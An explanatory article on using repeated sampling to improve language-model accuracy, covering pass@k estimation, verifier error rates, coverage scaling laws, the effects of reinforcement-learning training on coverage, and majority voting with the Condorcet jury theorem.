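# Repeated sampling and selection: using compute to make AI output more reliable

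## Many attempts, one chosen answer: the basic terms

Repeated sampling means giving an AI model the same task many times and keeping one of the answers. A model that solves a problem three times in ten will probably solve it at least once in five tries. If some rule can then pick out a correct answer, the user gets a more reliable result than from a single request. Five tries take roughly five times as much computing power as one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) describes repeated sampling as a standard way to improve the accuracy of language models and of agents, which are models that work in a loop with tools such as a search engine or a code editor.

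### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of a token is proportional to exp(score / T), where T is a setting, the temperature. A random draw then decides which token comes next. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy customer-service agent with four possible next steps, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

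| Next step | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 87% | 64% | 45% |
| Escalate the case | 9% | 20% | 25% |
| Ask for details | 4% | 14% | 21% |
| Deny the request | under 1% | 2% | 8% |

Given the same request at temperature 1, this agent looks up the order about 64 times in 100 and escalates about 20 times. Each choice affects later ones, because the model computes its next scores from text that includes the chosen token. In an agent, a different token can also mean a different tool call, whose result affects everything after it.

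As T approaches zero, the top-scoring token wins every time, so at temperature zero the answers ought to be identical. In practice they often aren't. In an experiment in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, 1,000 runs of one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman at temperature zero gave 80 different texts. All of them agreed for 102 tokens. Then 992 went on to give his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The cause was server load: the number of requests that a server handles together changes the order in which it adds up numbers, and so the rounding. (On some models users can't count on choosing the temperature anyway. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that setting it can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5.)

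Repeated sampling depends on this variation, though many users find it a nuisance. If a model gave the same wrong answer every time, sampling it 100 times would use 100 times the compute without producing a correct answer. Some extra randomness can help. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found that one of their smaller models did best at temperature 0.2 when it had one try at each programming problem, and at 0.8 when it had 100 tries and only one needed to work.

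### Two things have to go right

An *attempt*, or sample, is one complete, separately generated answer to a task. It can be a single number or the result of hours of work. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which tested models on real GitHub bug reports, counted the whole exchange between the model and its editing tools as one attempt. The *generator* is the model or agent that produces the attempts. A *verifier* is anything that accepts, rejects or scores an attempt, such as a program that checks formal proofs, a suite of software tests, a reward model (a model trained to give scores), or a general-purpose model acting as judge. The *selector* is the whole rule that turns many attempts into one submitted answer or none.

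The chance of ending up with a right answer then splits into two factors, as Iyengar writes it:

P(a right answer is submitted) = P(at least one attempt is right) × P(the selector picks a right one, given that one exists)

The first factor, averaged over a set of tasks, is the *coverage*, or pass@k for k attempts. It is the share of tasks on which at least one attempt is right. More attempts can raise coverage but never lower it. They can lower the second factor, because each new attempt may add a wrong answer that gets picked.

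Chen and colleagues found a large gap between how often at least one attempt was right and how often the chosen attempt was right. Their model Codex-S solved 37.7% of 164 short Python problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts, at least one was right on 77.5% of the problems. But when they had to submit a single attempt without running the tests, and chose the one whose tokens the model had rated most probable on average, they solved 44.5%. This method therefore yielded a right program on only 57% of the problems that had one among the attempts, and captured only 6.8 of the 39.8 percentage points that the extra 99 attempts could have added.

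*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) measures the second factor alone by keeping only problems on which a pool of 32 attempts held both right and wrong answers. On Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, taking the most common answer failed in 24.7% of these pools, while a trained verifier failed in 3.1% on the same attempts. Choosing also seems to be the harder part for agents. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), coverage on coding and tool-use tasks kept rising up to 16 attempts, while the gains from voting had begun to flatten.

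The vocabulary in this literature is not settled. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) uses "parallel scaling" for generating many independent attempts. Brown and colleagues call the second factor "precision", a word that other authors reserve for a narrower quantity. Iyengar counts a majority vote as a kind of verifier.

### Three selectors

*Majority voting* submits the answer that the most attempts agree on. *Best-of-n* generates n attempts and submits the one that a verifier scores highest. *Accept-or-reject sampling* generates attempts until a verifier accepts one or the budget runs out. Suppose the right answer to some problem is 24, and a generator and an imperfect verifier produce the following:

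| Attempt | Answer | Verifier's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 24 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 18 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 18 | 0.40 |

Majority voting submits 18, and best-of-n submits 20. Accept-or-reject sampling with a pass mark of 0.75 stops at the second attempt and submits 24, the correct answer, without generating the other three attempts. This was luck, and with slightly different scores either of the other rules could have been the one to get it right.

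The rules also have different requirements. Majority voting needs no verifier, but it does need answers that can match. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, restrict it to problems whose final answer comes from a fixed set, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Two correct proofs of a theorem will hardly ever match word for word, so counting votes would require a test for whether two proofs are equivalent. Best-of-n needs only a ranking, and it always submits an answer, even if every attempt is bad. Accept-or-reject sampling needs a yes or no on each attempt, and it can end without an answer. This is very useful where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer. Experimenters handle an empty result differently. Iyengar counts it as a failure, whereas Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification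 Pay Off?*, submit the last of ten attempts if the verifier has accepted none.

Repeated sampling is different from letting a model think for longer. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) distinguishes methods that generate many candidates and select one from methods that refine a single solution, either by reasoning at length or by criticising and revising a draft. A long chain of reasoning is still one attempt, even if the model changes course several times, because each part builds on the text before it. A new attempt starts without that text, including any mistakes in it. A system can do both, for instance by revising each of five drafts and then voting, and the paper acknowledges that the distinction is not always clear.

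It has also become harder to say what happens inside an attempt. Lu and colleagues searched model outputs for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of the outputs of Qwen3, a Chinese family of reasoning models, compared with 1–2% for the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. In Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, thinking mode is always on. Such models may therefore have done a good deal of checking before a selector receives an answer, and Lu and colleagues suspect that this is why these models gain so little from judging their own finished work again.

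### How a verifier can be wrong

Three numbers describe a verifier that accepts or rejects each attempt. The *true-positive rate* is the share of right attempts that it accepts, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong attempts that it accepts. Both describe how the verifier treats attempts already known to be right or wrong. *Precision* is the share of accepted attempts that are right, so it describes what the user receives.

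Take a generator whose attempts are right with probability 0.30, and a verifier that accepts 90% of right attempts and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, on average:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Wrong | 7 | 63 | 70 |
| Total | 34 | 66 | 100 |

Precision is 27 / 34, or 79%. It is easy to misread a false-positive rate of 10% as meaning that 10% of accepted answers are wrong. The real figure is 21%, because wrong attempts outnumber right ones to begin with. On harder tasks it gets worse: with the same verifier and a generator that is right 5% of the time, about two thirds of accepted answers are wrong. (The published terms invite the confusion. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, use "false positive rate" for the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which is 1 minus precision.)

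With a single attempt, requiring the verifier's approval lowers the chance of submitting a right answer from 0.30 to 0.27, because the verifier rejects three right answers in every hundred attempts. The user gets no answer in 66 cases out of 100, but the answers in the other 34 are much more trustworthy. Extra attempts make it less likely that the user gets no answer. With five, coverage is 1 − 0.7^5 = 0.83, and accept-or-reject sampling submits a right answer 69% of the time, a wrong one 18% of the time, and nothing 13% of the time. In terms of the two factors, 0.69 is roughly 0.83 × 0.84. A larger budget would shrink the 13%, but the precision of submitted answers would stay at 79%.

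A verifier with no false positives never accepts a wrong answer. Stroebl and colleagues call this an oracle verifier, and their example is a proof checker, a program that tests every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. If the false-positive rate is zero and the other numbers stay the same, five attempts give a right answer 79% of the time and no answer the other 21%. The verifier still rejects a tenth of right attempts, but with enough attempts the chance of getting a right answer approaches 1. A proof checker's guarantee covers only the statement as written in the formal language, which may not be what the writer meant. Software tests and model judges are imperfect verifiers. They accept some wrong attempts, and no amount of further sampling reveals which ones.

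These calculations assume that every task is equally hard and that attempts fail independently of one another. Real tasks vary widely in difficulty. Chen and colleagues show three of their Python problems that their largest model solves in a single attempt with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005.

### Early history

Four early papers on sampling many attempts from a language model and selecting among them appeared between July 2021 and March 2022, using models far weaker than those of 2026. Chen and colleagues, at OpenAI, applied pass@k, a measure that Kulal and colleagues had used in 2019, to their code model Codex, which solved 28.8% of problems with one attempt and 70.2% with 100. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, published three months later, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), also at OpenAI, trained one model to generate solutions to school mathematics problems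 and another, the verifier, to score them. Sampling 100 solutions per problem and returning the one with the top score improved results about as much as using a model 30 times larger. Beyond 400 solutions the results got worse, which they attributed to wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. Wang and colleagues, at Google, used no trained verifier and instead chose the most common answer, a method they named self-consistency. With 40 attempts per problem, it raised the accuracy of the PaLM-540B model on similar school problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. AlphaCode, built by Li and colleagues at DeepMind, generated up to a million programs for one contest problem, discarded about 99% of them for failing the example tests in the problem statement, grouped the rest by behaviour, and submitted at most ten.

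### Attempts in place of reviewers

In all of these experiments, the researchers had an answer key, or hidden tests that served as one, so they could measure how often the selector was right. New research has no answer key, so when an AI system produces a new proof or a large change to a program, mathematicians have to read the argument or engineers have to review the code to find out whether it is any good. Their review is slow and expensive compared with generating another thousand attempts. For automated research, where AI systems do most of the work, the practical question is whether extra attempts can replace that review.

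With the numbers above, going from one unchecked attempt to five attempts and an imperfect verifier raises the share of tasks that end with a right answer from 30% to 69%. But about one in five submitted answers is still wrong, and because nothing marks the wrong ones, a reviewer who has to catch them must read every submitted answer. The extra computing has made those answers more reliable but hasn't yet reduced the work of reviewing them.

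## Coverage: how often at least one attempt is right

Coverage is the upper limit on the accuracy of repeated sampling, because a selector can pick a right answer only if at least one attempt is right. How fast coverage rises with more attempts depends on the model's average accuracy, and often more strongly on whether its failures are spread evenly across tasks or concentrated on a few hard ones.

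### Estimating pass@k

The obvious way to measure pass@k is to make k attempts at each task and count the tasks with at least one right answer. That gives a noisy figure. Researchers usually make a larger number of attempts N, count the right ones c, and compute for each task

pass@k = 1 − C(N−c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m, and is zero if k is larger than m. They then average over the tasks. The fraction is the share of all possible k-attempt selections that contain only wrong attempts. Suppose a model makes five attempts and gets one right, and we want pass@2. Five attempts form ten pairs, six of those pairs contain no right attempt, and the estimate is 1 − 6/10 = 0.40.

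The formula, which Chen and colleagues introduced with Codex, gives an unbiased estimate of coverage. Any k attempts chosen from the N are independent, so if the true solve rate is p, they are all wrong with probability (1 − p)^k. Averaging over every possible choice leaves that expected value unchanged. Using the observed solve rate of 1/5 to compute 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 gives an estimate that is too low on average, because it also counts "pairs" that consist of the same attempt twice. The formula does not work when k exceeds N.

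### Small models with ten thousand attempts

In 2024, Brown and colleagues made the first systematic measurements over a very wide range of k. They used five sets of tasks: school mathematics problems (GSM8K), harder competition problems (MATH), competition problems restated for the proof checker Lean (MiniF2F-MATH), programming contests (CodeContests) and GitHub bug reports (SWE-bench Lite). They made up to 10,000 attempts per problem on the first four sets, but stopped at 250 on the bug reports to save money.

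| Model | Tasks | Coverage, one attempt | Coverage, many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000) |
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250) |
| Pythia, all eight sizes | CodeContests | 0% | 0% (10,000) |

The best published single-attempt system at the time, which combined two stronger models, solved 43% of SWE-bench Lite. The Pythia models solved no programming contest problems even with 10,000 attempts at each, probably because they had seen too little code in training.

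The 57% for a model with only 160 million parameters is somewhat suspect. An attempt on MATH counts as right if its final answer matches the key, and many answers are small whole numbers that a model will eventually guess by luck. *Beyond Pass@k*, discussed below, makes this objection more generally. The objection is much weaker for programs, which have to pass a set of tests, and doesn't apply to Lean proofs.

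Brown and colleagues also compared prices on SWE-bench Lite, with the same editing tools for every model:

| Model | Attempts per issue | Issues solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

Five attempts by a cheap model beat one attempt by an expensive model at under a third of the price. But the cheap model is counted as successful whenever any of its five attempts passes the benchmark's tests, which a user with a new bug does not have. Which model size gives higher coverage for a fixed amount of computation also depends on the task. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter version on three of the task sets, but the larger model was almost always the better choice on CodeContests.

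### Why the curve rises so slowly

If all the bug reports were equally hard, a model that solves 15.9% of them in one attempt would cover 1 − 0.841^5 = 58% in five attempts. DeepSeek's coverage at five attempts was 29.6%, and it needed 250 attempts to reach 56%.

Brown and colleagues found that a simple formula fits most of their curves:

coverage ≈ exp(a·k^b), with a and b both negative

At k = 1 the formula gives e^a, the single-attempt success rate. As k grows, k^b approaches zero and coverage approaches 1. For the SWE-bench figures, a = −1.84 and b = −0.21 give a curve through both endpoints. At five attempts the curve gives 27%, fairly near the measured 29.6%. If it continued to hold, doubling the attempts from 250 to 500 would raise coverage from 56% to about 61%. The formula's fit is visibly off for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the Lean problems.

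For any single task with solve rate p, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. At a 10% solve rate, this chance halves about every seven attempts. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) traced the slower curve for a whole set of tasks to averaging. They plotted the Pythia models' results on 128 MATH problems separately and found the expected exponential fall on each problem, but the average over the problems fell as a power law, in proportion to k raised to a fixed negative power.

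A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose the solve rates p of a set of tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average chance that all k attempts fail is then the integral of (1 − p)^k from 0 to 1, which equals 1/(k+1). On average, 10% of tasks remain unsolved after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. A single task with the average solve rate of 0.5 would have a 0.2% chance of remaining unsolved after 9 attempts. The difference comes from tasks with solve rates near zero. After k attempts, the unsolved tasks are mostly those with solve rates below about 1/k, so the coverage curve depends on how many such tasks there are.

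Schaeffer and colleagues proved more generally that if the density of solve rates p behaves like p^(α−1) near zero, the average failure rate falls like k^(−α) for large k. Under mild conditions the converse also holds, so a power law in the average implies that many tasks have solve rates close to zero. When the average failure rate is small, it nearly equals −log(coverage), which gives the formula of Brown and colleagues with b = −α.

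Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, had reached much the same result from a model in which each task's failure rate comes from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. Fitting the model to data from Brown and colleagues typically gave an exponent, α, of about 0.35. According to *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), halving the share of unsolved tasks multiplies the number of attempts needed by 2^(1/α), which is about seven at that exponent. Starting from 100 attempts, the first halving takes about 700 and the second about 5,000.

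(Levi also got a good fit from a rival assumption, that successive attempts at the same task become less and less independent. But attempts generated separately from the same prompt are independent by construction, and the one-at-a-time curves of Schaeffer and colleagues fall as independence predicts. Uneven difficulty looks like the right explanation here.)

### Tasks that are almost never solved

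A forecast of coverage can be badly wrong if it ignores that some problems are harder than others. In an example that Iyengar published in October 2026, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem had that solve rate, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. The measured rates for the individual problems give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

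Enough attempts can solve a problem that a model almost never solves. With 10,000 attempts, the same model had solved all but two of the 128 problems, though some of those late successes may be lucky guesses. On CodeContests, however, the larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed all 10,000 attempts on 87 of 140 problems. Its solve rate on each of these may still be above zero, since 10,000 straight failures are compatible with a rate of up to about 3 in 10,000. Where the rate is zero, more sampling cannot help, so coverage can never exceed the share of tasks with a solve rate above zero.

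Some tasks are never solved because the benchmark contains errors. Llama-3-70B-Instruct couldn't reach 100% coverage on the GSM8K problems that Brown and colleagues used because the answer key was wrong for one of them.

Much stronger systems also leave some tasks unsolved. Iyengar counted results from 175 coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 GitHub issues that people had checked for solvability. Each agent had made one attempt per issue. Together, the agents solved 474 issues, a coverage of about 95%. No agent solved the other 26, and 67 issues, including those 26, were each solved by fewer than 5% of the agents. Different systems tend to fail on the same tasks, so a bigger pool would help less than it would if their failures were independent.

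### Forecasting from few attempts

Most users can't make ten thousand attempts per task, particularly when one attempt takes hours of agent work. They would like to forecast coverage at a thousand attempts from just a few per task.

Suppose a model makes one attempt at each task and succeeds on 30% of them. If every task has a solve rate of 0.3, ten attempts per task would cover 97% of the tasks. If the model always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the others, ten attempts would cover only 30%. Trying more tasks once each gives a more precise estimate of the 30% but cannot distinguish the two cases. A second attempt at each task can, because two right answers would occur on only 9% of tasks in the first case, compared with 30% in the second.

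Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, proved that the problem persists for any number of attempts. If p is a task's solve rate, the success counts from n attempts per task determine the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^n over the tasks, but nothing else about the distribution of solve rates. The average chance that all k attempts fail is the average of (1 − p)^k, which expands into powers of p up to p^k, so the counts determine coverage only up to k = n. Beyond n, except in special cases, several values of coverage fit the same data equally well, and adding tasks does not narrow the range.

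Singh and Singh used the data of Brown and colleagues to calculate how wide the range of possible failure rates can be, assuming an unlimited supply of tasks to remove ordinary sampling noise. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, with 16 attempts per task, the failure rate at 1,000 attempts could be anywhere between 0.09% and 17%. The estimate from the full data is 6.7%. With 64 attempts per task, the range narrows to between 6.6% and 6.8%. Sampling noise makes the range wider for the 128 tasks actually used, but Singh and Singh did not calculate by how much.

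Anyone who wants a single forecast from little data has to assume a shape for the distribution of solve rates. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, assume a beta distribution. Their method has three steps:

1. Record the number of attempts and the number of successes on each task.
2. Find the parameters α and β of the beta distribution that make those counts most probable. (The counts then follow what statisticians call a beta-binomial distribution.)
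3. Forecast coverage as 1 − B(α, β+k) / B(α, β), where B is the beta function. With α = β = 1 the solve rates are spread evenly, and average failure is 1/(k+1) as before.

The more common method of predicting coverage fits a straight line to the logarithms of measured pass@k against the logarithm of k. Kazdan and colleagues object that the measured points all come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated. They also object that a power law may hold only at values of k far beyond those measured. In their tests, the straight-line method sometimes predicted coverage above 100%.

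They also make more attempts on harder tasks. Each new attempt goes to the task with the fewest successes so far, and ties go to the task with the fewest attempts. At large k, the model will solve a task whether its solve rate is 0.25 or 0.75, so extra attempts on easy tasks improve the forecast very little. On three datasets with 10,000 recorded attempts per task, their forecasts were closer to the true coverage than those of the older methods. Their data could not show whether this holds for solve rates below 1 in 10,000.

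Singh and Singh then tried beta-binomial forecasts themselves, using 64 attempts per task. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, the forecast failure rate at 1,000 attempts was 8.7%, tolerably close to the rate of about 6.6% in the full data. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct on GSM8K, the forecast was 0.001% against about 0.2%, too low by a factor of 200. One problem in that set had 13 right answers in 10,000 attempts, while every other problem had a solve rate above 20%, and a smooth beta curve cannot capture one isolated hard task. Such forecasts can be useful, but they are least reliable for the rare hard tasks, which determine coverage at large k.

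### Coverage and consistency

Coverage rewards a system for being right once. Many users need it to be right every time, and for them the relevant measure is pass^k, the share of tasks on which all k attempts are right. The estimator has the same form as before, C(c, k) / C(N, k). Two imaginary systems that both score 90% on one attempt show how far the measures can diverge:

| | One attempt | pass@8 | pass^8 |
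|---|---|---|---|
| System A solves every task 90% of the time | 90% | 99.999999% | 43% |
| System B always solves 90% of tasks and never solves the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |

With a perfect verifier, two attempts per task would raise System A's success rate to 99%. Repeated sampling doesn't help System B, where eight attempts cost eight times as much and still solve 90% of tasks. Without a verifier, System B may well be preferable. A company that runs the same 50 routine jobs every night would probably prefer it, because the same five jobs fail each time and staff can take those over, whereas under System A a different few jobs fail each night. Both systems would score about 90% on a benchmark that runs each task once. Running every task twice would distinguish them, because System A gets both attempts right on 81% of tasks and System B on 90%.

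*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes a measure between these extremes called Cover@τ, the share of tasks that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. At τ = 0.85, System A scores 100% and System B scores 90%. At τ = 0.95, System A scores 0% and System B still scores 90%. The paper proposed the measure out of worry about lucky guesses at numerical problems. A threshold such as τ = 0.2 removes most of these guesses.

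### What training does to coverage

Real models fall somewhere between A and B, and training can change where a model falls. Since about 2024, developers have trained reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts problems with known answers, a program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. This raises single-attempt accuracy, often by a lot.

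Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained with reinforcement learning with their base models on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters covered about 9 percentage points more of the problems at k = 128 than its trained version. In another training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 kept falling.

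Solve rates on individual problems show that training had moved the model towards System B. After training, more problems had solve rates near 100%, fewer had low but positive rates, and more had rates of zero.

Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' lead. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems the base model could solve, and for 24 of the 25 problems, at least one attempt had reasoned correctly. By contrast, distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, raised coverage at every k they measured.

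The result started a long dispute. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are right, and concludes on that measure that RLVR promotes correct reasoning. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that coverage may narrow early in training and widen if training continues long enough. The evidence for this widening is mixed. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) examined ProRL, a model with unusually long training, and found that it stayed ahead of the base model on some kinds of puzzle up to the largest k tested, but that the base model overtook it on others.

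A more basic objection is that many of the crossings may not be real. Chen Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, re-tested nine public RLVR models under the limits on answer length common in earlier work, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. Only one showed a statistically supported crossing, and that result was narrow and did not hold after correcting for the number of tests. The length limits also distorted the comparison, because an answer that hits the limit counts as wrong and base models write longer answers. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one base model hit the limit in 30.6% of its attempts and its trained version in 12.2%. The two models' curves did not cross at that limit, but they clearly did at 32,000 tokens on the same 1,000 problems.

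Yang then ran a cleaner test with 1,060 competition problems and the longer limit. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model in coverage somewhere between about 10 and 60 attempts. One of them, DeepScaleR, was 7.6 points ahead at one attempt and 2.0 points behind at 128. For two 7-billion-parameter models, the data did not support a loss. So the effect exists in some models, but it is smaller than the early plots suggested.

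The same paper gives the most convincing explanation of the loss at large k. The base model solved each of two problems from a 2024 mathematics contest in 14 of 128 attempts. After the ProRL training, the model solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. On average, training helped even on the hard problems. The loss came from 2–3% of the problems, on which the trained model kept repeating one wrong answer, often the base model's own most common mistake. This loss hardly shows at small k, because the base model rarely solved these problems anyway. But over 256 attempts, a fall in the solve rate from 1% to 0.01% cuts the chance of at least one success from 92% to 2.5%. In Yang's own training runs, measured directly up to 4,096 attempts on 3,000 problems, all four reinforcement-learning versions fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind. A version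 trained on worked solutions stayed ahead throughout.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through RLVR training and found some that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts but the trained model could solve. More problems went from solvable to unsolved, which hid this gain in the overall figure. When training used only problems that the base model had failed eight times out of eight, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. The loss of coverage may come largely from continuing to train on problems the model can already solve.

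However, the gain in new problems looks small. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Shan Yang (2026) compared 20 released models with the models they started from. He split each improvement in single-attempt accuracy into three parts: finishing within the token limit, being right more often, and solving problems that the starting model had got wrong in all eight attempts. The third part added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four problem sets. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, about five held up when he generated new attempts or read the solutions.

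Theory gives some reason to expect a trade-off. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which problems share a common stock of strategies. Once the strategies have become specialised, any update that raises average single-attempt accuracy must lower the solve rate on at least one problem. The curves must cross if these losses reach the hardest problems, but the trade-off alone does not guarantee a crossing.

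For five or ten attempts, the trained model is almost certainly the better generator, since the supported cases of an earlier version overtaking it in coverage all occur at higher numbers of attempts. With a proof checker and a budget for thousands of attempts, it may be worth giving some of them to an earlier version of the model or to one trained differently. The main comparisons here used open models of at most 32 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the much larger commercial models of 2026. Extra coverage also helps only if the selection method can pick out the correct answers, and Brown and colleagues found that majority votes and reward models stopped improving after about 100 attempts while coverage kept rising.

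## Majority voting: choosing the most common answer

Majority voting is the easiest selection method to set up because it needs no verifier. It works when the model's most frequent answer to a question is correct. When that answer is wrong, adding more votes makes the outcome worse, even though coverage keeps rising.

### How self-consistency works

Self-consistency, the method that Wang and colleagues introduced, has three steps:

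1. Prompt the model to write out its reasoning before it answers.
2. Generate many solutions at a temperature above zero.
3. Extract the final answer from each solution, ignore the reasoning, and submit the answer that occurs most often.

Majority voting is based on the assumption that a problem often has several valid routes to its one right answer, while mistaken reasoning tends to lead to many different answers. If this is true, the right answer can get the most votes even when most attempts are wrong.

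Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability that the model assigned to the solution's text. On school mathematics this gave 74.1% accuracy, about the same as the 74.4% from a plain count, because the model assigned its solutions roughly equal probabilities. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), later variants that weight votes by the model's confidence need fewer attempts for the same accuracy.

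The gain depended on the model. On arithmetic, voting raised accuracy by 3 to 7 points for UL2, the weakest model in the original experiments, and by 9 to 24 points for the larger LaMDA-137B.

The third step requires care because a program that treats "0.5" and "1/2" as different answers splits the vote between them. *When More Sampling Hurts* left the MATH problems out of one of its voting measurements because its program for extracting numbers could not read the expressions in the answers.

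### The Condorcet jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet analyzed majority voting by a jury choosing between two options, one of them right. Each juror is right with the same probability p, independently of the others. If p is above 1/2, a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict, and the probability that it does approaches 1 as the jury grows. If p is below 1/2, that probability approaches 0.

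For an odd number of votes N, the chance that the majority is right is the binomial sum

P(majority right) = Σ C(N, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(N−j), for j from (N+1)/2 to N

The last column of this table averages over a set of questions, half with p = 0.8 and half with p = 0.4:

| Votes | p = 0.6 | p = 0.4 | p = 0.8 | Half 0.8, half 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
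| 5 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| 11 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.51 |

The columns for 0.6 and 0.4 are mirror images. Voting amplifies whichever answer the model already prefers.

Separate attempts by one model at the same question satisfy the independence assumption. *When More Sampling Hurts* compared five separate sessions on the same 500 problems and found that the solve rate on a given problem barely changed between them (a correlation of 0.0007, where 1 would mean that each session's attempts are all right or all wrong together). Votes from different models or judges often violate the assumption because they share errors. For a single model, the problem is that p is above 1/2 on some questions and below it on others.

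### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

The last column of the table goes up to 0.63 and then sinks towards 0.50. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, gives the exact change in accuracy from adding two votes to an odd number N:

change = C(N, (N+1)/2) · [p(1 − p)]^((N+1)/2) · (2p − 1)

Two extra votes matter only when the count was decided by a single vote. They can turn a narrow loss into a win if both are right, or a narrow win into a loss if both are wrong. The sign of 2p − 1 says which is more likely, and the power of p(1 − p) says how quickly the effect dies away. For the two kinds of question in the example, the changes in percentage points are:

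| Votes | Questions with p = 0.8 | Questions with p = 0.4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | +9.6 | −4.8 | +2.4 |
| 3 to 5 | +4.6 | −3.5 | +0.6 |
| 5 to 7 | +2.5 | −2.8 | −0.2 |

Accuracy on the easy questions rises a lot at first, but after a few votes the model gets nearly all of them right, so more votes add little. Votes on the hard questions are closer to an even split, so accuracy on them keeps falling for longer.

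Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, found this pattern in real data. They put multiple-choice questions to GPT-3.5 up to 1,000 times each. Accuracy rose with the first votes and then declined on AVERITEC, a set of 500 claims to check against evidence, and it also rose and fell on high-school physics questions. The paper calls a question easy if an unlimited vote would get it right and difficult if the vote would get it wrong. The model answered one easy question correctly 67% of the time. On one difficult question, it chose the right answer 34% of the time and a particular wrong one 56% of the time, so a large enough vote will always get it wrong. In slides about the work, Chen classed 53% of the physics questions as easy and 47% as difficult, so an unlimited vote would get 53% of them right.

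For a mixture of two kinds of question with two possible answers, Chen, Davis and colleagues derived the best number of votes. If a share α of the questions has solve rate p₁ above 1/2, the rest have solve rate p₂ below 1/2, and accuracy does rise before it falls, the peak is near

N* = 2 · log[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / log[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))]

With α = 0.5, p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.4, this gives 5.4, which agrees with the peak at five votes in the table.

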